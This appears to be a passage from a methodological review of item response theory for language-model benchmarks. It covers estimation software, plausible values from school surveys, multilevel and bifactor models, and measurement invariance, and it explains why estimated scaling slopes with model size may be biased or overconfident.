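The integral has no exact formula, so software approximates it. Quadrature replaces it with a sum over a grid of abilities, perhaps 21 points from −4 to 4. Expectation-maximisation (EM) then alternates between two steps. In the expectation step, the software uses the current parameters to calculate how probable each grid point is for each language model. In the maximisation step, it divides each language model among the grid points in proportion to those probabilities, treats the ability at each point as known, and refits the difficulties and the regression line.

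This works well for one or two abilities, but a general factor and six specific factors require 21⁷ grid points, or 1.8 billion, per language model. In the bifactor structure, the specific factors are unrelated once the general factor is given, so the software can handle them one at a time with 6 × 21 × 21 = 2,646 points. Contributor effects undo much of that reduction because they link all the language models from one contributor.

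The Laplace approximation needs no grid. It finds the peak of the function inside the integral and replaces the function with a bell curve that has the same height and curvature at that peak. The area under the bell curve has a simple formula. The approximation is accurate when there are many answers from which to estimate each unknown, but can be poor for an item that only a few language models attempted.

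Metropolis-Hastings Robbins-Monro (MH-RM) replaces the grid with random draws. One cycle has three stages:

1. The software draws abilities. Suppose a language model's current value is 0.2 and the software proposes a random move to 0.5. For each value, it multiplies the probability of the model's answers by the height of the normal curve for its size. If the result is higher at 0.5, the move goes ahead. If it is only 40% as high, the move goes ahead with a probability of 0.4. The software repeats this for every language model, and does the same for the contributor effects.
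2. It treats these draws as known and works out how to improve the parameters. For a Rasch difficulty, it compares the expected and actual numbers of correct answers. If the draws imply 60 correct answers and the language models gave only 52, the difficulty should rise. For the scaling slope, it compares the drawn abilities with the current line, as in an ordinary regression.
3. It moves the parameters part of the way, because the draws are random. If the slope is currently 0.80 and the draws point to 1.10, a step of one tenth takes it to 0.83. The steps get smaller over the cycles, so the random errors average out.

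Hardy and colleagues chose MH-RM because their likelihood has many dimensions and several peaks. Each draw contains seven numbers, one for each ability, so the algorithm doesn't need a seven-dimensional grid. It can still settle on a lower peak, so running it from several starting points is prudent.

Full Bayesian sampling also draws the parameters, starting from prior distributions that describe which values are plausible before the answers are observed. It produces a large sample of plausible slopes whose spread includes the uncertainty about difficulties and discriminations. It works with many dimensions but may need thousands of passes through the data.

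Variational inference is faster than sampling. It fits a simple distribution to approximate what sampling would produce. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* used it on about 14 million answers from 1,000 language models to the 14,042 multiple-choice questions in MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 subjects. But in simulations by Qu and colleagues, the variational package py-irt was substantially less accurate than the other methods, and they left it out of their tests on real benchmarks.

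### What common software can fit

All the packages below can include model size as a predictor of ability. They differ mainly in whether they can also estimate discriminations and include random effects for contributors.

| Software | Main methods | Estimates discriminations? | Contributor effects? |
|---|---|---|---|
| mirt (R) | EM with quadrature, MH-RM | yes | yes, with MH-RM |
| lme4 (R) | Laplace approximation | no | yes |
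| TAM (R) | EM with a grid or simulated points | yes | no |
| Stan, NumPyro | Bayesian sampling, variational inference | yes | yes |

lme4 is convenient for Rasch-type regressions, including those with item features, item residuals and interactions. It cannot fit a bifactor model with free discriminations, because discrimination times ability is a product of two unknowns and lme4 accepts only sums. Stan and NumPyro can express almost any of the equations, but the analyst has to write the response model out and check that the data can determine its parameters.

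Software may fail to fit a response model even if it lets users specify one. Qu and colleagues ran mirt's EM algorithm on the answers of 2,211 language models to six benchmarks. It failed to converge on the four largest benchmarks, which had between 1,192 and 12,032 items. They attribute this to ill-conditioned data, such as items that nearly every language model gets right or wrong. Their own algorithm ran 41 to 86 times faster than the fastest alternative, but it treats abilities as fixed and does not include a regression on language model size.

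The model specification in the mirt code printed with *AI Cartography* assigns the general factor only to the first benchmark's items, but the study's equation assigns it to every item. Anyone reusing the code would have to correct the specification.

### Constraints, priors and subsets of items

The slope in a one-step fit still depends on the analyst's choice of unit. In the running example, setting the standard deviation of all abilities to 1 gives a slope of 1.0, while setting the standard deviation of the remainder ε to 1 gives a slope of 1 / 0.6 = 1.67. With the second choice, a capability on which language models of the same size differ little will have a steep slope for that reason alone.

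The direction of the scale also has to be fixed, because reversing the sign of an ability and of all its discriminations leaves the fit unchanged. Qu and colleagues do this by requiring discriminations to be zero or positive. One drawback is that an item with a wrong answer key, which stronger language models fail more often, would get a discrimination of zero instead of a negative value that could expose the error.

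Priors keep estimates finite when the data contain little information about them. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, used a weak penalty on extreme values, which has much the same effect as a prior. They needed it because many MMLU items hardly separated the language models. Of 270 high-school mathematics items, 121 had an estimated discrimination of zero, which leaves their difficulty undefined.

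A prior on the scaling slope requires more caution. With an estimate of 1.0 and a standard error of 0.127, a normal prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.2 would shrink the slope estimate to 0.71, while one with a standard deviation of 2 would leave it almost unchanged.

When a benchmark has too many items for the software, the analyst can fit the response model to random subsets and combine the results. Hardy and colleagues do this with hundreds of subsets. They weight each slope by 1 / SE², where SE is its standard error, so imprecise fits count for less. The combined standard error is 1 / √(sum of the weights), which assumes the fits are independent.

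That assumption makes the result look too certain for language models in general. If 500 subsets each gave a standard error of 0.127, the formula would return 0.006. But the same 100 language models answer every subset, so their remainders ε do not average out. Even if their true abilities were known, the standard error would be 0.075. The 0.006 can describe how precisely repeated sampling of items estimates the slope for these 100 models, but not how much the slope might differ for another 100.

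### Few language models, many items

School tests typically have many more test-takers than items, while benchmarks often have many more items than language models. Adding items improves the estimate of each language model's ability, but estimating difficulty and discrimination more precisely requires more language models. If P(1 − P) averages 0.15, the standard error of a Rasch difficulty is about 0.26 with 100 language models and 0.08 with 1,000.

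The effective number of language models can be far smaller than the number of entries. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* found that its 1,000 leaderboard entries reduced to 869 distinct language models and only 50 combinations of model family and size. It treats this duplication as harmless for item parameters, but Takayama and Shimizu warn that related language models can violate the independence assumed by their standard errors for items. Treating related language models as independent can also make a scaling slope look more precise than it is. With the spread of sizes and remainders used earlier, and abilities known exactly, the slope's standard error would be 0.024 with 1,000 unrelated language models and 0.106 with 50.

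In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested how well the usual tools work on such data. They took item parameters and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks, then simulated answers under three common response models and 18,000 conditions. They compared marginal maximum likelihood, Bayesian sampling, variational inference and a neural-network method like the one Zhou, Huang and colleagues propose in *Lost in Benchmarks?*.

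The classical methods could become infeasible on large benchmarks. The faster ones could handle the largest benchmarks, but they could give unreliable rankings and item estimates when there were few language models or their abilities were far from normally distributed.

Jiang and colleagues examined rankings, predicted performance and item characteristics, not slopes on model size, so their results are only indirect evidence about mixed latent regression. Including model size relaxes the normality assumption but adds parameters to estimate from the same small set of language models.

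### Using answer probabilities

One remedy is to extract more information from each answer. On a multiple-choice item, a language model may give the correct option a probability of 0.55 or 0.95. Either way it usually scores 1, although the second answer is much more decisive. Takayama and Shimizu replace the 1 or 0 with the probability q itself, called a fractional response. Its contribution to the log-likelihood is

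q ln P + (1 − q) ln(1 − P)

This is the usual formula with q in place of y. It still leads to the right parameters if q equals P on average for language models of a given ability. The same fit can include language models for which we know only whether each answer was right or wrong.

In simulations with 100 items, the error in item parameters fell in proportion to 1 / √N for both right-or-wrong answers and probabilities, where N is the number of language models, but it was always smaller for probabilities. Adding probabilities from 50 language models to right-or-wrong answers from 100 others improved the item estimates slightly more than adding right-or-wrong answers from another 100. Adding right-or-wrong answers from a few language models to probabilities from 100 others made the item estimates worse at first, because the method gave the noisier answers equal weight. The size of these gains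 depends on how much the probabilities vary, which Takayama and Shimizu chose for the simulation rather than measured in real systems.

Real data also gave reason to doubt the assumption that the two formats agree on average. Takayama and Shimizu combined probabilities from the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking, with right-or-wrong answers from HELM, a Stanford evaluation project. For the 22 language models in both sources, the HELM answers tended to give higher ability estimates. Much of the gap seems to come from the format. A language model that gives the correct option a probability of 0.6 on every item has an average probability of 60% but an accuracy of 100%, because the correct option is always the likeliest. When Takayama and Shimizu counted the likeliest option as the language model's answer, accuracy came much closer to HELM's.

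The choice between scoring probabilities and scoring right-or-wrong answers matters for scaling because confidence may grow with size at a different rate from accuracy. The two formats could then give different regression slopes, and mixing them would confuse the two slopes if one format were more common among larger language models. Probabilities are also unavailable from some commercial systems, and from some language models that reason at length before answering.

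Using probabilities also does not increase the number of language models. In the running example, removing all error from the ability estimates would reduce the standard error of the slope from 0.127 to 0.075. Reducing it further would require more independently developed language models or a wider range of sizes.

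## How have education and psychology used these models?

Large school surveys had to measure ability from a few answers per person long before anyone tested language models. They relate achievement to gender, family background or schooling across a whole population, and don't need to give each pupil a mark. In *Estimation of Latent Group Effects*, Mislevy (1983) proposed estimating the effects of demographic groups by maximising the marginal likelihood of the item responses, without scoring anyone first. The best-known surveys still build on this idea, including the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests samples of US pupils, and the OECD's Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA), which tests 15-year-olds around the world.

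### Surveys in which no pupil takes the whole test

Covering a school subject takes far more items than one pupil can answer in a sitting. *What are plausible values and why are they useful?*, by von Davier, Gonzalez and Mislevy, describes a mathematics survey with 270 minutes of items and a two-hour session. The organisers split the items into six 45-minute blocks, A to F, and print six booklets (AB, BC, CD, DE, EF and FA). Each pupil answers one booklet, a third of the items. Every block appears in two booklets, so all the pupils can be placed on one ability scale.

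The drawback is that the survey measures each pupil poorly. According to NCES's *Estimation of Population and Student Group Distributions*, NAEP does not give pupils enough items for reliable individual scores. (NCES, the National Center for Education Statistics, runs the survey.)

Both surveys compensate with latent regression. The OECD's *PISA 2022 Technical Report* (2023) explains that the predictors of ability in PISA 2022 include nearly everything in the pupils' background questionnaire, such as gender, country of birth, activities and attitudes. The OECD first estimates the difficulty and discrimination of each item. It then holds these values fixed and fits a separate regression for each country. Although this method estimates the item values and the regression separately rather than together, it still doesn't reduce a pupil's answers to a single score before the regression.

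The regression covers several subjects at once and lets their residuals correlate, so a pupil's correct answers in reading also raise the estimate for mathematics. Pupils receive values even for core subjects in which they answered no items, though those values are more uncertain.

### Random draws in place of scores

von Davier and colleagues introduce plausible values with a basketball example. Pupils at School A make 50% of their free throws in the long run, on average, and pupils at School B make 70%. Within each school, the standard deviation is 10 percentage points. If one pupil from each school makes 6 out of 10 throws, the best guess at their long-run rates is 53% for the pupil from School A and 67% for the one from School B. Ten throws are weak evidence, so the school average still counts for a lot.

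Best guesses, however, vary too little. In a simulated group of twenty pupils from School A, the true rates had a standard deviation of 9.5 points. Luck raised the standard deviation of the observed percentages to 17.6, and shrinkage lowered that of the best guesses to 5.0. Plausible values came closer to the true spread. Each is a random draw from the distribution of rates that remain credible given a pupil's throws and school, and two sets of draws had standard deviations of 10.1 and 10.0.

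The same effects appear in ability estimates. Von Davier and colleagues simulated 4,000 pupils who each answered 8 items. Half the pupils were from a higher socioeconomic group and half from a lower one.

| Estimate of ability | Gap between groups | Standard deviation within the higher group |
|---|---|---|
| True abilities | 1.40 | 0.72 |
| Shrunk towards the common mean | 1.11 | 0.66 |
| Shrunk towards each group's mean | 1.37 | 0.53 |
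| Unshrunk, corrected for bias | 1.27 | 0.80 |
| Plausible values | 1.35 | 0.69 |

Shrinking the estimates towards the common mean cut the gap by a fifth, just as it flattens a scaling slope. The unshrunk estimates also understated the gap, by 9%, because their errors do not average to zero on such a short test. With 24 items, that bias almost vanished. Only the plausible values came close to both the true gap and the true spread.

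Plausible values are unsuitable as individual scores because they differ from draw to draw, and because two pupils with identical answers but different backgrounds have their values drawn from different distributions.

### How surveys draw and combine plausible values

PISA draws ten plausible values per pupil in each subject, and NAEP draws twenty, according to NCES's *Using Population-Structure Model Parameters to Create Plausible Values*. Each PISA draw has three stages:

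1. Software draws a set of regression coefficients from a normal distribution around their estimates.
2. It combines these coefficients with the pupil's background and answers to calculate the mean and variance of the abilities the pupil might have.
3. It draws an ability from a normal distribution with that mean and variance.

The first stage carries uncertainty about the regression itself into the plausible values.

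Mislevy (1991), in *Randomization-Based Inference about Latent Variables from Complex Samples*, applied multiple imputation, Donald Rubin's method for missing data, to the values of ability that nobody can observe. An analyst calculates the statistic of interest, such as a slope, once for each of the U sets of plausible values, then averages the results. The variance of that average is

V = W + (1 + 1/U) × B

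W is the average of the ordinary sampling variances, which arise because the survey tests only some pupils. B is the variance of the statistic across the sets, which arises because each pupil's answers give only limited information about that pupil.

For the 100 invented language models in the previous section, each set of plausible values would give a slope with a standard error of about 0.075, calculated as if the abilities were known. The slopes would also vary between sets, with a variance of about 0.0105. With ten sets, the combined standard error is √(0.0056 + 1.1 × 0.0105) = 0.131, slightly above the correct 0.127 because only ten sets are used.

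A common shortcut is to average each test-taker's plausible values and analyse the averages. This discards B and shrinks the spread again. In the simulation with 8 items, it reduced the standard deviation within the higher group from 0.69 to 0.56.

### What happens when the regression omits a variable

If a survey leaves parental income out of the regression, a researcher who later uses its plausible values to compare richer and poorer pupils will find too small a gap, because the values for both groups shrink towards the same mean. Taking more draws doesn't help, because they all come from distributions with the wrong centre. In the simulation above, leaving out the socioeconomic group would give a gap of about 1.11 instead of 1.40.

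NCES's *Potential Bias in Analysis Results Using Variables Not Included in the Model* confirms that analyses usually underestimate the effect of a variable omitted from the model. The bias is small if pupils answer many items or if the included variables predict the omitted one. In an analysis of NAEP's 1988 reading data, the potential bias was below 5% in simple regressions on an omitted variable and below 10% in multiple regressions.

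Leaving a variable out of the model that generates plausible values biases later estimates of its effect. A strong correlation with the included variables reduces this bias in a simple regression but increases it in a multiple regression that also contains those variables. This is because the plausible values preserve the part of the effect that the included variables can predict and shrink the rest, and the multiple regression estimates the effect from the part that was shrunk.

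To limit bias, the surveys include almost all their questionnaire variables in the regression. They first condense the variables into principal components, which are uncorrelated combinations that capture most of the variation. In 1992, NAEP began keeping enough components to account for 90% of the variance, which limits the average bias to 10% in analyses of the original variables. PISA 2022 kept enough to account for 80%, with at most one component for every 15 pupils.

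The same caution would apply to published plausible values for language models. If size were the only predictor in the regression, anyone who later used the values to study chat tuning would probably underestimate its effect.

### Pupils within schools

Adams, Wilson and Wu (1997), in *Multilevel Item Response Models*, observed that latent regression is already a two-level model, since answers belong to pupils and pupils belong to a population. Their two-level approach is formally equivalent to NAEP's, except that it uses a different class of response models and estimates the item parameters and the regression together. They also noted that more levels could be added.

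Fox and Glas (2001), in *Bayesian Estimation of a Multilevel IRT Model Using Gibbs Sampling*, added a level to the model for groups such as schools. They estimated all the unknowns jointly with Gibbs sampling, which repeatedly draws each set of unknowns given the others. Because the regression predicts ability rather than a test score, the same analysis can include pupils who took different tests.

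School effects in education correspond to the contributor effect cₛ in language models, and ignoring them overstates the evidence in the same way. The standard PISA 2022 design called for at least 150 schools per country and 42 pupils from each, or 6,300 pupils. If schools accounted for 30% of the variance in ability, a national average estimated from these pupils would be about as precise as one estimated from 6,300 / (1 + 41 × 0.3) = 474 pupils chosen independently.

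PISA accounts for schools by adding a measure of each school's performance to the predictors instead of using a random effect. It calculates standard errors by repeating the analysis on reweighted versions of the sample. In *Randomization-Based Inference about Latent Variables from Complex Samples* (1991), Mislevy derived plausible values for a regression with fixed effects and proposed a version with random effects for samples of pupils within schools. Tiandong Li took up the random-effects version in a 2012 dissertation with the same title.

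Education researchers also use multilevel models to separate differences within schools from differences between them. A pupil's family income may matter less than the average income of the school's intake, or the reverse. The regression can have a slope for each:

θₚ = α + β_W(xₚ − x̄ₛ) + β_B x̄ₛ + cₛ + εₚ

Here x̄ₛ is the school's average, β_W is the slope within schools and β_B is the slope between them. For language models, x would be log size and s the model family. Suppose ability rises by 0.8 logits per tenfold increase in size within families, but by 1.4 between families because the developers of larger models also have better training data. A single slope would fall between the two and overstate what a developer could expect from enlarging a model and changing nothing else. Splitting the slope relaxes the assumption that cₛ is unrelated to size, but families with only one size provide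 no information about β_W.

### A psychological test built from features

The verbal aggression data that Wilson and De Boeck analysed are useful for explaining difficulty because the test's designers built the items from a plan. They combined four frustrating situations with three behaviours (cursing, scolding and shouting) and two modes (wanting to do it and doing it), which makes 24 items. Someone else is to blame in two of the situations, where a bus fails to stop or a clerk's faulty information makes the person miss a train. In the other two, a shop closes just as the person arrives, or a phone call ends because the person has run out of coins. The analysis counts "yes" and "perhaps" as 1 and "no" as 0.

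In Wilson and De Boeck's linear logistic test model, an item's difficulty is the sum of the effects of its features. A higher difficulty means fewer people report the reaction the item describes.

| Item feature | Contribution to difficulty, in logits |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.31 |
| Doing instead of wanting | +0.67 |
| Someone else is to blame | −1.03 |
| Cursing | −1.03 |
| Scolding | +0.02 |
| Shouting | +1.01 |

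The easiest reaction to endorse is wanting to curse when someone else is to blame, with a predicted difficulty of 0.31 − 1.03 − 1.03 = −1.75. The hardest is actually shouting when nobody else is to blame, at 0.31 + 0.67 + 1.01 = 1.99. A student with an average tendency towards aggression has an 85% chance of endorsing the first and a 12% chance of endorsing the second.

The person predictors were gender and anger questionnaire score. The 73 men were about 0.3 logits more aggressive than the 243 women, but the standard error was about 0.2, so the true difference could be zero. Each point of anger adds 0.057 logits, so for a student who scores ten points above average, the two chances rise to about 91% and 19%. About 12 points of anger offset the gap between wanting and doing, since 12 × 0.057 is 0.68.

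The item features explained difficulty far better than anger explained the differences between students, partly because the designers controlled what went into each item. They also crossed the features, so every behaviour appears equally often in every situation and mode, and the analysis can separate the effect of shouting from the effect of blame. In a benchmark that takes its items from existing exams, longer questions may also involve rarer facts and more steps, which would make the separate weights much harder to estimate.

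### Predicting difficulty in an operational test

Test companies need to know how hard a new item is before it counts towards anyone's score. They normally find out by piloting it on hundreds of people, and they use item features to reduce this piloting. *BERT-IRT* (Yancey, Runge and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Duolingo English Test, which universities use for admissions, shortened its pilots this way.

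The items come from short passages whose first and last sentences are intact. In the sentences between, the second half of every other word is missing. The test-taker completes these words, and each is an item with its own difficulty and discrimination. BERT-IRT predicts both from 15 hand-made features, such as how common the word is and how many letters are missing, and from 3,840 numbers that the language model BERT produces for the word and its passage. Each item also has residuals for difficulty and discrimination. A penalty holds them near zero until there are enough answers to justify larger values, so the estimate relies on the features at first and on the item's own data later. To simplify the fit, Yancey and colleagues took each person's ability from other parts of the test and treated it as known.

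The method was tested on about 3,000 passages with 50,000 missing words. On most measures, it matched or beat the usual response model while using roughly 50 answers per item instead of 200. For passages not in the training data, the predicted success rates of items correlated 0.88 with the actual ones. The correlation fell to 0.76 when the training data contained no word with the same stem, such as "work" for "worked". Some of the accuracy therefore came from related words in the training data, which wouldn't help with an unfamiliar kind of item.

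Duolingo then piloted 1,039 new passages written by the language model GPT-3, collecting about 20 answers per item, a tenth of the usual number. The new passages replaced roughly a third of those in use, and later checks found no significant effect on the test's reliability or validity. Because many items contribute to each test score, this result doesn't show that each item's estimated difficulty was accurate.

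BERT-IRT is also better for predicting difficulty than for explaining it. Used alone, the numbers from BERT gave a correlation of 0.84 on new passages, compared with 0.69 for the hand-made features. But the individual numbers from BERT have no meaning, so a test designer cannot learn from their weights what makes a word hard, whereas the weights for blame or shouting can be interpreted.

Alina von Davier's 2026 proposal for automated test development cites more recent work by Nydick and colleagues, who designed scalable Bayesian explanatory response models for even larger banks of automatically generated items. These banks are sparsely linked, meaning that few test-takers answer both items in any given pair, so the models have to use item features for information that shared answers would normally provide.

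### Treatments that help on some items more than others

In an education experiment, researchers assign some pupils to a new programme and compare their test results with those of the other pupils. A single average effect may hide large differences between items. Gilbert, Kim and Miratrix (2023), in *Modeling Item-Level Heterogeneous Treatment Effects With the Explanatory Item Response Model*, estimate an effect for every item:

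logit(P) = θₚ − bᵢ + (τ + tᵢ)Tₚ

Tₚ is 1 for pupils in the programme and 0 for the others. τ is the programme's average effect, and tᵢ is the difference between its effect on item i and that average. If log model size replaces Tₚ, τ becomes the scaling slope and tᵢ becomes the random slope of item i, so the statistical question is the same.

Gilbert, Kim and Miratrix applied the model to a reading comprehension test that about 8,000 third-grade pupils took online after a literacy programme. The average effect was indistinguishable from zero, but they found effects on particular items using the item-level model. Their simulations showed that ignoring differences between items can make standard errors too small and produce too many false positives.

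In an invented example, a programme has an estimated average effect of 0.15 logits on a 20-item test, with a standard error of 0.05 from the sampling of pupils, so the effect is three standard errors from zero. If the programme's effect varies across items with a standard deviation of 0.3, the choice of items contributes another 0.3 / √20 = 0.067, and the total standard error is √(0.05² + 0.067²) = 0.084. The effect is then only 1.8 standard errors from zero. The larger standard error is the right one for a claim about items of this kind in general, but 0.05 is enough for a claim about these 20 items.

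In *Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Item-Level Outcome Data*, Gilbert, Himmelsbach and colleagues (2025) extended the analysis to 75 datasets from 48 randomised trials in education, economics and health, with 5.8 million answers. They found that the item-level model gave more meaningful standard errors in many settings and let researchers estimate how far an effect would generalise to untested items.

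Total scores can also mislead about who benefits from a programme. In *Disentangling Person-Dependent and Item-Dependent Causal Effects* (2025), Gilbert, Miratrix and colleagues showed that a programme that helps weaker pupils more can produce the same pattern of scores as one that helps more on easier items. Suppose a test has an easy item with b = −2 and a hard one with b = 2, and a programme adds 0.5 logits on the easy item and nothing on the hard one. A weak pupil with θ = −2 gains 6.1 percentage points on average over the two items, and a strong pupil with θ = 2 gains only 0.4. The programme seems to favour weak pupils, although its effect on each item, in logits, was the same for both pupils. If it had added 0.5 logits on both items, the gains would have been 6.7 and 6.5 points. Researchers can distinguish the two explanations by analysing answers to individual items rather than total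 scores.

Language models present the same ambiguity. If scores grow fastest among weak models, increased size may help those models more, or it may help more on easy items. The experiments have an advantage over most scaling studies because researchers assign pupils to programmes at random, while larger language models usually differ from smaller ones in more than size.

### From pupils to language models

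The equations don't require human test-takers, but much of the surveys' authority comes from how they choose pupils. The OECD's Secretary-General, Cormann (2026), reported in *International launch of PISA 2025* that more than 760,000 students in 91 countries and economies took the latest test, a sample carefully chosen from about 33 million. The OECD defines the target population in advance as 15-year-olds attending school in grade 7 or above, so a standard error indicates how far a result might be from the result of testing that whole population.

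Researchers have no comparable list of language models to sample from. A public leaderboard contains whatever models people chose to submit, and the standard error of a scaling slope measures uncertainty about the slope in a hypothetical population of models that arise in the same way. Plausible values do not correct for this selection, because they account for uncertainty about the abilities of the test-takers in the data, not for test-takers missing from it.

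PISA requires at least 250 answers to an item before it estimates separate parameters for one country and language, and Duolingo's traditional pilots collected 200 answers per item. A study of 100 language models falls short of both numbers. But each language model can answer every item, while a pupil answers only a small share, so plausible values would matter mainly for short benchmarks and for the specific factors in a bifactor model.

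Independence is the hardest condition to transfer to language models. A pupil usually belongs to one school, which makes the school effect easy to specify. A language model can be a merger of two others from different families, or its developers may have trained it on answers from a competitor's model. A single family effect does not capture either kind of connection. Multiple-membership models are a partial solution. Education researchers use them to give pupils who change schools a weighted mixture of school effects. Applying them to a merged language model requires knowing its ancestors and roughly how much each contributed, which the people who submit models do not always disclose.

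## What must be true for a scaling slope to mean what it says?

The claim that an ability rises by β logits for each tenfold increase in size rests on six assumptions, one of which is that the language models are independent of each other. An analyst can test most of these assumptions on the table of answers, but needs evidence from outside the table to test whether items are equally difficult for small and large language models of equal ability, and whether any unrecorded cause of ability varies with size.

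### Answers that share more than ability

Under local independence, a language model with a 50% chance on each of two items gets both right 25% of the time. If the items are two wordings of one question, the figure could be close to 50%. Items can also share a passage or an answer format, and a language model that cannot produce the format will fail every item that requires it.

The software counts every answer as new evidence, so overlapping items make a test look more precise than it is. Suppose a 100-item test consists of 20 questions in five near-identical versions each. If ability has a variance of 1 and P(1 − P) averages 0.15, the software reports a reliability of 0.94, but the test measures ability no better than 20 items would, with a reliability of 0.75. When the response model estimates discriminations, the repeated questions also look unusually discriminating because they predict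 one another well. The estimated ability then shifts towards whatever those questions have in common, which changes its slope too.

A simple check uses the residuals, yₚᵢ − Pₚᵢ, which are the differences between each answer and its predicted chance. The analyst correlates the residuals of two items across all the language models, and the result should be near zero. Hardy and colleagues use a more formal check called the modification index. They write local independence as a table of covariances between item residuals in which every entry off the diagonal is zero. The index estimates how much the fit would improve if one of those entries could vary, without refitting the response model:

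MI = U² / I

U is the slope of the log-likelihood as that entry moves away from zero, and I is the corresponding curvature, after allowing for the other parameters. If the entry's true value is zero, the index exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time. U / I estimates the size of the entry.

For example, U = 30 and I = 100 give an index of 9 and a residual correlation of 0.3, which is substantial. With thousands of language models, U might be 300 and I 10,000. The index is again 9, but the correlation is only 0.03. A test of 100 items also has 4,950 pairs, and about 250 of them would pass the 3.84 threshold by chance. Hardy and colleagues therefore average the estimated correlations over many random subsets of items and look for those that persist. In their leaderboard data, some correlations persisted under every factor structure they tried.

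The analyst can delete duplicates, score all the questions on one passage as a single item worth several points, or add a random effect for each cluster of items. Adding residual correlations one at a time until the fit looks good is riskier, because every extra parameter improves the fit to the data at hand, even if it only captures noise.

### Does a good fit justify a general factor?

If the response model has too few abilities, a slope mixes capabilities that grow at different rates. Residual correlations can reveal this problem. If mathematics items still correlate with one another after the analyst has accounted for a single ability, they probably need their own factor. Analysts usually fit several structures and compare them. The bifactor model often fits best, though psychometricians disagree about how much its better fit proves.

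The critics' case rests on fit propensity, a response model's tendency to fit well regardless of the data. *Parsimony in Model Selection* (2020) reviews the evidence. Bonifay, Lane and Reise argued in 2017 that the bifactor model may be good at fitting random noise. That year, Bonifay and Cai found that a bifactor model had a higher fit propensity than two other models with the same number of parameters. The usual penalties for complexity count parameters, so they would not remove this advantage. In 2016, Reise and colleagues reported that a bifactor model of a self-esteem questionnaire helped explain inconsistent patterns of answers, but that one factor was enough for most respondents.

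Software can add to the problem. *Exact Exploratory Bi-factor Analysis* (2024) presents a method for finding a bifactor structure and notes that the method always returns one, even when that structure doesn't fit the data. The method performed well on simulated data from an approximate bifactor model. For other data, the paper recommends testing the fit and, if necessary, letting items depend slightly on a second specific factor.

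Hardy and colleagues defend their choice with two more checks. They test predictions on answers left out of the fit, where flexibility alone should help less. They also shuffle the items between benchmarks, keeping the number of items in each, and refit. If the fit hardly worsens, the benchmark labels contributed little to it. These checks are better evidence than a fit index, but they don't settle what the general factor means. Hardy and colleagues acknowledge that bifactor models are known to attribute too much to the general factor in human data, and that nobody has studied whether this also happens with language models. If it does, the general factor would absorb part of the specific factors along with their growth, so general ability would appear to scale while specific skills appeared not to improve.

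### General and specific factors that both depend on size

A standard bifactor model defines its factors as uncorrelated. That definition conflicts with a regression in which size predicts both of them:

θₚ₀ = β₀xₚ + εₚ₀

θₚₖ = βₖxₚ + εₚₖ

Suppose the remainders ε are unrelated to each other and to size. The only thing the factors then have in common is x, so

Cov(θ₀, θₖ) = β₀ βₖ Var(x)

Even if the remainders in a latent regression are uncorrelated, its factors will correlate through size. Their covariance, β₀βₖVar(x), is zero only if one of the slopes is zero or all the language models are the same size. With β₀ = 1, βₖ = 0.5 and Var(x) = 0.64, the covariance is 0.32. If both remainders also have a variance of 0.36, the factors correlate at 0.44.

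Fitting a standard bifactor model first and then regressing its factors on size gives different slopes. In the example, θ₀ has a variance of 1, so it predicts a part of θₖ equal to 0.32θ₀. If the other specific factors don't grow with size, the standard model assigns this part to general ability. The new specific factor is θₖ − 0.32θ₀, and its slope is 0.5 − 0.32 × 1 = 0.18. Almost two-thirds of the specific growth has moved to the general factor, although the answers are the same.

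Psychologists have had similar trouble finding the causes of general and specific traits. *Explaining general and specific factors in longitudinal, multimethod, and bifactor models* (2018) warns that relating predictors directly to both kinds of factor often leads to misspecified models and biased estimates. In *Bifactor Models for Predicting Criteria by General and Specific Factors*, Eid, Krumm and colleagues (2018) instead use the factors to predict an outside variable, and describe cases where the data cannot determine the coefficients.

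Scaling slopes have the same weakness when all the items in each benchmark depend on the general and specific factors in the same proportion, because we then cannot tell from the answers how much growth to assign to each factor's slope.

One remedy is to leave a reference benchmark without a specific factor. The general factor then represents the ability that benchmark measures, and the specific slopes of the other benchmarks describe growth relative to it. Another remedy is to drop the general factor and use a separate ability for each benchmark. Reporting each item's total gain, aᵢ₀β₀ + aᵢₖβₖ, also helps because it does not depend on how the analyst divides growth between the factors.

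### Items that become easier for reasons other than ability

Measurement invariance means that an item has the same difficulty and discrimination for small and large language models of equal ability. To see what happens without it, let each item's difficulty change with size at its own rate δᵢ, so that it equals bᵢ + δᵢx. The Rasch regression becomes

logit(P) = α + (β − δᵢ)xₚ + εₚ − bᵢ

The answers determine only the difference β − δᵢ for each item. Adding 0.4 to β and to every δᵢ changes no prediction, so a shift in difficulty common to all the items looks exactly like a change in ability.

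Suppose a test has four items. For each tenfold increase in model size, the log-odds of a correct answer rise by 1.0 on items 1 and 2 and by 0.6 on items 3 and 4. The scaling slope then depends on which items the analyst treats as stable.

| Items treated as stable | Scaling slope | Items 1 and 2, per tenfold increase | Items 3 and 4, per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1.0 | no change in difficulty | 0.4 harder |
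| 3 and 4 | 0.6 | 0.4 easier | no change in difficulty |
| All four, on average | 0.8 | 0.2 easier | 0.2 harder |

All three rows fit the answers equally well. In each, the two pairs differ by 0.4 logits, because differences between items are identifiable even when the common shift is not. A test for differential item functioning uses this fact. The analyst picks some items as anchors, assumes that their difficulties are stable, and adds an interaction between size and each of the other items in turn. The analyst then drops any anchor that looks unstable and repeats the test. This works when only a few items' difficulties change with size. If most of them shift together, the procedure treats those items as stable and flags the ones that are actually stable.

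A common shift is a realistic worry with language models. Small models may fail questions they could otherwise answer because they don't follow the required format, and large models may have memorized more test questions that leaked into their training data. Either would make the slope steeper. Question selection may also steepen it. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that benchmark designers implicitly tune their tests to separate current and near-future language models. A designer who keeps only questions that large models answer correctly and small ones miss selects items with unusually steep gains.

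Changing the test can help show how much of the slope comes from the test itself. Suppose a simpler answer format raises the scores of 1-billion-parameter language models by 0.5 logits but those of 100-billion-parameter models by only 0.1. The old format then accounted for 0.4 logits of the growth between the two sizes, or 0.2 logits of the slope per tenfold increase in size. Newly written questions can similarly serve as anchors for estimating the effect of leaked ones.

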